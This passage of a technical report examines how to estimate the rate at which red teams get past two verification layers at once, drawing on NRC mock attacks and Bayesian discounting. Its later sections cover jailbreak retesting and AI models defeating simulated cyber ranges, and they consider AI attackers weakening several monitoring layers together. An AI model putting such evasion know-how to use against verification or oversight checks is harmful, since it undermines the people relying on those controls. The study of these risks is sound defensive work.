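Organisers can often use a harmless substitute for a real attack. A controller can play an inspector who has accepted a bribe, a batch of test chips can carry a planted fault, and dummy files can stand in for secrets. These substitutes show what would happen if the attack succeeded, but not how likely a real inspector is to take a bribe. That probability belongs in c in the formula above. For attacks with no substitute, the organisers should publish what they excluded and which layers each exclusion could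 affect.

### What mock attacks on nuclear plants record

The NRC has long experience with these compromises from its force-on-force exercises, mock attacks that test the guards at US nuclear sites. These exercises concern physical security, not treaty verification, but they also pit a skilled team against several defences at once.

In 2025, inspectors first studied each site's defences and rehearsed attacks on a model of it. They then wrote scenarios aimed at the site's possible weaknesses, with advice from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command. At power plants, a mock adversary force tried to reach and simulate destroying enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or spent fuel. Its abilities could not exceed the design-basis threat, a set of weapons, tactics and other characteristics that the site must be able to defend against. One guard force took part in the exercise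 while another protected the site.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* gives these results for 2025, from 17 inspections at power plants and one at a nuclear fuel facility:

| Outcome | Meaning | Exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The site carried out its protective strategy effectively | 30 |
| Marginal | The guards prevented the loss of a full set of target equipment, but the attackers reached part of it | 1 |
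| Ineffective | The site did not show that it could carry out its strategy effectively | 2 |
| Indeterminate | Something skewed the exercise so much that nobody could determine the outcome | 0 |
| Cancelled | Bad weather (2) or a lapse in government funding (1) | 3 |

Two of the 33 completed exercises (6%) were ineffective. This is not the probability that a real attack would succeed. Targeting known weaknesses should raise the figure, while advance notice and limits on the attackers should lower it, and we cannot tell from the published numbers which effect is larger. The NRC also counted eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, but it did not list how many exercises took place in each of the earlier years, so readers cannot calculate a rate for that period.

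The public counts also cannot show how the defences depend on each other, because they give one outcome for the whole site, with no separate results for fences, alarms and guards. The detailed findings are in a nonpublic enclosure because they could help an attacker. A verification campaign would need to keep its attacks similarly secret, but it could publish the number of trials for each pattern of outcomes across the layers without describing how the red team got past any of them.

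The indeterminate category can also bias the estimate, because someone decides after an exercise whether it counts. One of the NRC's examples is an exercise in which guards stop the attackers with methods that the site's strategy did not anticipate. Discarding such exercises would remove some successful defences from the record, while discarding exercises because of control failures could favour either side. Organisers of a verification campaign should write the rules for discarding trials beforehand and publish the estimate with the discarded trials counted both ways.

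Cancellations may also bias the estimate. If storms make it harder for cameras and guards to spot intruders, cancelling exercises in bad weather means the results mainly describe security in good weather. The funding lapse is less of a worry because it had nothing to do with any site's defences.

#### Changes to the exercises in 2026

In February 2026, the NRC's staff proposed changes that would narrow what the exercises test. The NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) describes an industry-developed scoring system that would limit how many elements of the design-basis threat a scenario can combine. The staff also planned to stop staging some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through unattended openings (narrow passages across a security boundary), and to look for those weaknesses in other inspections instead. The staff's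 reasons are practical, but a tactic that is hard to simulate may still work well in a real attack.

Sites could also write the scenarios themselves. The NRC would choose the targets, the lines of attack and the attackers' characteristics, and would have to approve the finished scenarios. That review reduces the conflict of interest but does not remove it, because the site still decides many details of its own test.

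The staff also wanted to drop the labels "effective" and "ineffective" because it believed that they had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and that artificial features such as time-outs can skew the outcome. In the NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026), issued in April, the commissioners approved this change and the larger role for sites, but rejected the staff's request for two exercises per inspection and kept one. The staff had warned that a single exercise may end quickly or test only a narrow line of attack. After the current three-year cycle, the NRC is to move to observing one exercise that the site conducts itself.

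The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees this as part of a longer retreat. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it’s September 10, 2001*, it accuses the agency of undoing its post-9/11 improvements, first under industry pressure and now at the Trump administration's direction. The staff may be right that guards learn more when exercises aren't scored. But the change is a clear loss for anyone estimating how often the defences fail, because the staff expects future reports to Congress to omit formal outcomes. A verification campaign can avoid this conflict by giving operators ungraded feedback and keeping the scored record separate.

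### Advance notice

The NRC tells sites about inspections in advance, partly for safety and partly so that they can organise the two guard forces. Power Magazine reports that sites also need time to assemble people to control and monitor the exercise. The schedule is secret from the public, according to the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, but the defenders know it. From 2027, the NRC will leave three weeks between inspectors' two weeks on site, which could give a site more time to prepare.

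Notice can affect several layers at once. Suppose each of two layers depends on human operators and misses 5% of violations when they are alert and 20% when they are not. Suppose also that both sets of operators are alert on half of all days, and always on the same days, perhaps because they share a manager. If the layers are otherwise independent, they jointly miss

(0.05² + 0.20²) / 2 ≈ 2.1%

of violations. With notice, everyone is alert on the day of the exercise, and the measured rate is 0.25%. The exercise also hides the dependence that comes from shared lapses, because no lapses occur.

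Covert tests reduce this problem. At US airports, for example, government testers try to carry forbidden items past screeners who do not know they are being tested. But if a covert test ends when one check finds the item, nobody learns whether a later check would have found it too.

Verification exercises need less advance notice than mock attacks, because a staged AI training run does not put two armed groups on the same site. Organisers could tell operators only that trials will happen sometime during the year. Controllers would need a quick way to tell the governments involved that an alarm came from an exercise, before anyone makes a public accusation.

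### Staggered and simultaneous tests

Ma and colleagues suspect that staggered tests, which check one component at a time, produce different alpha factors from simultaneous tests, but they leave the question open.

The running example supports their suspicion. In the dependent case, testing both layers on 1,000 violations gives 50 joint misses in 150 miss events, an α₂ of one third. Now suppose the organisers test one layer on each violation, alternating between A and B, and test the other only after a miss. In 1,000 trials, the layer tested first misses 100 violations, and the other also misses 50 of those. The layers are the same, but α₂ is now one half. Pooling the two sets of trials gives 100 joint misses in 250 miss events, or 40%, which is wrong for both sets.

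The conditional miss probability is 50% under either scheme, so in this example an analyst could safely pool the data by using it instead of the alpha factor. Nuclear data are harder to reconcile if time passes between staggered tests. After one pump fails, for instance, the plant may repair a shared fault before testing the next pump, and so record a double failure as a single one.

Alternating which layer goes first is also an easy remedy for trials that end at the first detection. The trials in which B goes first give B's overall miss rate, which is missing from the 100 trials in which A always went first.

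### Biases and remedies

In the table, "too low" means that the campaign makes joint misses look rarer than they are.

| Design choice | Likely bias in the estimate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Ending each trial at the first detection | None in the joint miss rate, but dependence is unknown; it looks too low if unfinished results count as misses | Log alarms silently and let every layer finish, at least in a random sample of trials |
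| Stopping at the first joint miss and reporting 1/n | Too high | Use a Bayesian update on the full record, or stop at the third joint miss and apply the correction |
| Publishing only some campaigns | Too low if sponsors hide joint misses, too high if red teams publish only successes | Register every campaign beforehand and publish all the counts |
| Discarding trials after seeing the result | Either direction | Set the rules beforehand and publish the estimate both ways |
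| Granting a layer's defeat | Usually too low, but too high if the real defeat would have cost time or accomplices | Grant the cause of the defeat and leave both layers running |
| Forbidding bribery or supply-chain tampering | Too low, especially for joint misses | Use harmless substitutes and publish a list of exclusions |
| Letting defenders write the scenarios | Probably too low | Have an independent team write them |
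| Giving defenders advance notice | Too low | Announce a long period instead of a date |
| Cancelling trials in difficult conditions | Too low if the conditions also weaken the layers | Reschedule the trials for similar conditions |
| Pooling alpha factors from staggered and simultaneous tests | Too high for one scheme and too low for the other | Analyse them separately, or pool conditional miss probabilities if no repairs took place between tests |

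## Combining campaigns across teams, sites and time

One campaign will often produce only a handful of joint misses, so analysts will want to combine its results with those of other campaigns. Adding the counts is correct only if every campaign measured the same thing, but sites and teams differ, and the layers and attackers change over time.

### When to pool results

Pooling treats several campaigns as one. This is reasonable if they tested the same versions of the layers against the same class of attacker, with the same mixture of attacks and the same scoring rules. If the layers' miss rates differ between sites, pooling can make independent layers look dependent, as mixing novice and expert attackers does.

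Analysing each campaign alone avoids that problem but leaves very little data for each estimate. A hierarchical model is a compromise that gives each site or team its own dependence parameter and assumes that these parameters come from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates from all the campaigns together. The assumption suits sites that differ in ways nobody could have predicted. If the analyst knows beforehand that one site uses the same inspectors for both layers, they should include that difference in the model or analyse the site separately.

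Ma and colleagues recount that the NRC's 1998 guidelines listed a hierarchical model of the variation between plants as one way to build a prior, but the agency chose the mapping method. In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released HiBayES, a hierarchical framework for analysing evaluations of language models.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* that INL plans to replace the generic prior with the component-specific ones in its next official update. The 2010 white paper behind the generic prior recommended grouping categories with similar engineering and environments when narrow ones had too few events.

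### Three campaigns worked through

In this invented example, three sites use the same two layers, A and B. The conditional miss probability is the chance that B misses a violation that A has missed. Across the three sites, A missed 40 violations and B also missed 10 of them, so the pooled estimate is 25%.

A beta distribution with a mean of 25% and a weight of s events can describe how the sites vary. A small s means that they vary a lot. If A missed n violations at a site and B also missed k of those, the site's estimate is

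(k + 0.25s) / (n + s)

| Site | Missed by A | Also missed by B | Site alone | s = 2 | s = 10 | s = 40 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2 | 10% | 11% | 15% | 20% | 25% |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 29% | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 46% | 38% | 30% | 25% |

The estimates move towards each other as s rises. With s at 10, site 3's estimate moves halfway to the common mean, while site 1's moves only a third of the way because that site has twice as much data.

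Three campaigns provide little evidence about which s is right. Compared with a single rate shared by all sites, the results are about 1.5 times as probable with s at 10, 1.4 times as probable with s at 40, and half as probable with s at 2. An analyst who considered all four possibilities equally plausible beforehand would average over them and get 18%, 27% and 33% for the three sites. An analyst who pooled the sites unless a chi-squared test found a significant difference would report 25% for all three, because the p-value is 0.053, just above the usual threshold.

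The choice matters most for a site that nobody has tested. The pooled estimate of 25% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. With s = 10, the rate at a fourth site has a standard deviation of 13 points even if the common mean is exactly 25%. That mean is also estimated from the same 40 misses, so a full analysis would give it a prior too, which would make the rate at the fourth site more uncertain.

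None of these estimates shows whether an evasion that works at one site would work at the next. The NRC's database has a similar gap because it records common-cause failures within a single reactor unit. Some risk models apply estimates from this data to equipment in different units, and Ma and colleagues report concern that this is too pessimistic, since the links between units are probably weaker. INL plans a limited study of the question. Verification sites might be more strongly linked than reactor units. If every site relies on the same on-chip security features, one flaw could affect them all, and three campaigns that found it would partly repeat one another.

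### Discounting old campaigns

Medical statisticians often want to use patients from earlier trials without giving them the same weight as new ones. For this they use the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen introduced in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data to a power a between zero and one:

prior for p ∝ (likelihood of the old data)ᵃ × initial prior

The weight ranges from zero, which discards the old data, to one, which pools them fully. For example, an old campaign of 60 trials with three joint misses has a likelihood proportional to p³(1 − p)⁵⁷. A weight of 0.25 raises this likelihood to the power 0.25, giving p^0.75 × (1 − p)^14.25, so the campaign counts as 15 trials with 0.75 joint misses.

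Suppose a new campaign has three joint misses in 30 trials. Ignoring the initial prior, the combined estimates are:

| Weight of the old campaign | Old campaign counts as | Combined joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing | 10.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 joint misses in 15 trials | 8.3% |
| 1 | 3 joint misses in 60 trials | 6.7% |

The discount reduces the old campaign's weight but leaves its observed rate at 5%. If the true rate has risen since then, the combined estimate will still be too low.

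#### Justifying the discount

A weight of 0.25 looks arbitrary, but analysts can derive it from a judgement about how much the joint miss rate has changed. Chen and Ibrahim showed in 2006 that the weight corresponds to the spread between groups in a hierarchical model, as *ANPP* (2024) notes. For a single old campaign, an approximate version is

a = v / (v + d²)

Here v is the sampling variance of the old estimate, and d is the standard deviation of the expected difference between the old and new rates. For 60 trials at a rate of 5%, v is 0.05 × 0.95 / 60, or about 0.0008. A weight of 0.25 then implies a d of 4.9 percentage points. The parties may find it easier to argue about d than about the weight.

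Under the same formula, a larger old campaign should get a smaller weight per trial. With the same d, a campaign of 600 trials should have a weight of about 0.03 and would count as 19 trials, only four more than the campaign of 60. A campaign of any size would count as at most 20, because more trials improve the estimate of the old rate but give no information about how far the rate has moved.

#### Testing the discount

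The new campaign can test the weight. The next table shows how probable two possible results would be under each weight, starting from a uniform initial prior.

| New result | Weight 0 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 joint misses in 30 trials | 3.2% | 13.9% | 15.0% |
| 9 joint misses in 30 trials | 3.2% | 1.8% | 0.1% |

Nine joint misses would be strong evidence against fully pooling the campaigns. Three would favour using the old data, but would hardly help in choosing between weights of 0.25 and 1.

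Larger campaigns do not remove this asymmetry. *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior* (Shen, 2023) shows that, for a broad class of models, a weight estimated from the data converges to zero if the old and new data differ at all, but does not converge to one if they agree perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) also concludes that complete discounting is possible and complete pooling is not. Agreement is weak evidence for full weight because a prior with a quarter of the weight is only twice as wide, so even perfect agreement can favour full weight over a quarter by a factor of at most about two.

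It is therefore better to choose the weight beforehand and use the new results as a check. *A Study on the Power Parameter in Power Prior Bayesian Analysis* (2022) lists expert opinion as one way to set it, along with criteria that measure conflict between the prior and the data. The parties to an agreement could register their values of d with the neutral body that holds their priors and publish the combined estimate for several weights.

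When there are several old campaigns, analysts can give each its own weight. *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) includes a method that links the weights through a common distribution, so that what analysts learn about one old source affects the weights of the others. Analysts can also mix a prior based on all the old data with a vague one, an option that *From priors to performance* (2026) compares with the power prior. If the old data match the new data poorly, the vague prior gets more weight, as in the earlier example of the mediator.

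### How the NRC retires old data

The NRC uses a simpler rule that gives full weight to failures inside a data window and none to those outside it. Its 2003 update dropped the years before 1985, its 2005 update those before 1991, and its 2009 update those before 1997. Each time, INL's reason was that common-cause events had been much more frequent in the excluded years.

The table shows the mean α₂ for groups of two in successive versions of the generic prior, from Ma and colleagues' 2021 report.

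| Version of the prior | Years of data | Mean α₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 1980–1995 | 4.7% |
| 2003 | 1985–2003 | 3.1% |
| 2005 | 1991–2005 | 4.1% |
| 2007 | 1991–2007 | 2.6% |
| 2021 | 1997–2015 | 2.05% |

A fall in the number of common-cause events is a good reason to drop old data when estimating how often such events happen. It is a weaker reason when estimating α₂, because single failures may have become rarer too. α₂ rose when the start of the window moved from 1985 to 1991. Its later fall from 4.1% to 2.6% is too large to come from two extra years of data alone, so INL probably also changed its method or its coding of events. Organisers of verification campaigns should check whether the dependence itself has changed before discarding old trials.

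The NRC now uses a rolling 15-year window. The last update covered 2006 to 2020, and the next will cover 2011 to 2025. Common-cause events fell from 32.8 a year in 1997–2001 to 3.3 a year in 2017–2020, though this count is broader than the one used for the generic prior. Ma and colleagues warn that the lack of failures will make estimates increasingly difficult and that the NRC may need a new method. Gradually discounting older events would help, since they would lose influence without dropping out all at once.

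### Joint misses after a repair

A verification campaign changes the system it measures if builders fix the weaknesses it finds. If an attack got past both layers and builders then repaired them, the recorded miss describes an earlier version of the layers. But an analyst who deletes that miss from the record assumes that the repair worked and left no related weakness.

Deleting joint misses from the record once they are repaired can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose the organisers run five campaigns of 20 trials each, and every campaign finds one new joint miss, which the builders fix before the next campaign starts. With those misses deleted, the record would contain no joint misses in 100 trials, which would put the upper 95% limit on the joint miss rate at about 3%. Yet the rate was 5% in every campaign, and there is no sign that it will be lower in the sixth. If the five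 campaigns had instead found three, one, one, none and none, the weaknesses might be running out. The organisers should therefore publish the number of new joint misses found in each campaign, including those since repaired.

The easiest way to test a repair is to repeat the original attack. If the organisers think there is a 70% chance that the repair closed the route, and that the attack would still succeed half the time if it didn't, three failed repetitions raise their confidence in the repair to 95% and five raise it to 99%. These repetitions do not count as new trials under the earlier counting rule.

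They also provide little information about related weaknesses. To find these, the organisers can tell a new team what caused the joint miss and ask it to exploit the same cause in another way. OpenAI used both kinds of test before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It retested the model against jailbreaks (inputs that get past a model's safeguards) from earlier testing periods, then ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers.

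The cause in the red team's log helps to decide how much of a repaired joint miss should carry over to the next estimate.

| Recorded cause | What carries over after the repair |
|---|---|
| Wrong setting at one site | Little at that site after a successful retest, but everything at sites that nobody has checked |
| Flaw in a shared supplier's product | Little for that flaw, but the supplier may have made similar mistakes elsewhere |
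| Corrupted reference data | Everything, unless the Verifier now collects or checks the data differently |
| Bribed or careless inspector | Nearly everything, because a replacement may behave in the same way |
| Unknown | Everything, because nobody can tell whether the repair addressed it |

The log should describe each cause in enough detail for a later analyst to tell whether a particular update removed the weakness. An entry such as "design error" would be too broad. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with the NRC's causal alpha factors, which rest on broad cause groups that are often a poor match for the deficiency being assessed.

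A repair can also create a new common cause of failure. If one supplier provides a software update for both layers, a fault in that update could disable both. A repair might also stop a layer from catching attacks it used to catch, so the organisers should repeat a few of the trials that ended in detection.

### Attackers who improve

Old results lose value as attackers improve, even if the layers stay the same. This can happen within months for red teams that use AI models. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026).

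Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A red team attacking this network would have recorded only failures with the older model and only successes with either newer one. AISI itself had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the test.

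The result does not transfer directly to verification. A setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, although they still had no login credentials. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) adds that the simulated network had no human defenders and that AISI ran the models without their usual safeguards. All the runs had the same target, so they show only how reliably the models can beat that network. Even so, AISI considers the results a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

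An earlier AISI analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, measures capability by how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and two newer models then exceeded that trend. At that rate, the AI attackers in a year-old campaign could handle tasks only about a sixth as long as those today's attackers can handle. The estimate is uncertain, partly because only six of the test tasks take an expert eight hours or more.

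Nobody knows how to convert task length into a joint miss rate, so these figures cannot set the weight in a power prior. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That advice in effect gives those analyses a weight of zero.

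Giving an old evasion campaign zero weight would discard too much. If nobody has repaired the layers, a stronger attacker can still use every route that worked before, so the old joint misses remain valid. The old detections become less relevant because a stronger attacker may succeed where the earlier one was caught. A power prior discounts joint misses and detections equally, so it leaves the old joint miss rate unchanged, even though better attackers should raise it.

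Rerunning some of the detected trials would show how much the joint-miss rate has risen. In the old campaign of 60 trials, three ended in a joint miss and 57 did not. Suppose the organisers pick 20 of those 57 at random, give the same assignments to a team with current AI models, and find that both layers now miss two of them. At that rate, about 5.7 of the 57 would now be joint misses, and adding the original three raises the estimated rate from 5% to 14.5%. The true rate for the new attackers is probably higher still, because they may also find routes that the old team never tried.

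AI assistance could change the dependence between layers as well as their miss rates. A model that is good at finding software flaws might weaken both on-chip checks and network taps while leaving interviews unaffected. It might also do work that once required accomplices, which would leave fewer potential whistleblowers. No published trial has tested either possibility.

Organisers can make their results easier to reuse by recording which model each team had, whether its safeguards were on, and how much computing it could use. The computing limit matters because AISI found that models in its simulated networks would probably have kept improving beyond the largest budget it allowed. The parties could also keep a small, fixed set of trials in reserve and rerun it whenever a clearly stronger model appears, rather than on a set date. If the new model gets past both layers in trials where its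 predecessor failed, the old detections need retesting before anyone relies on them.
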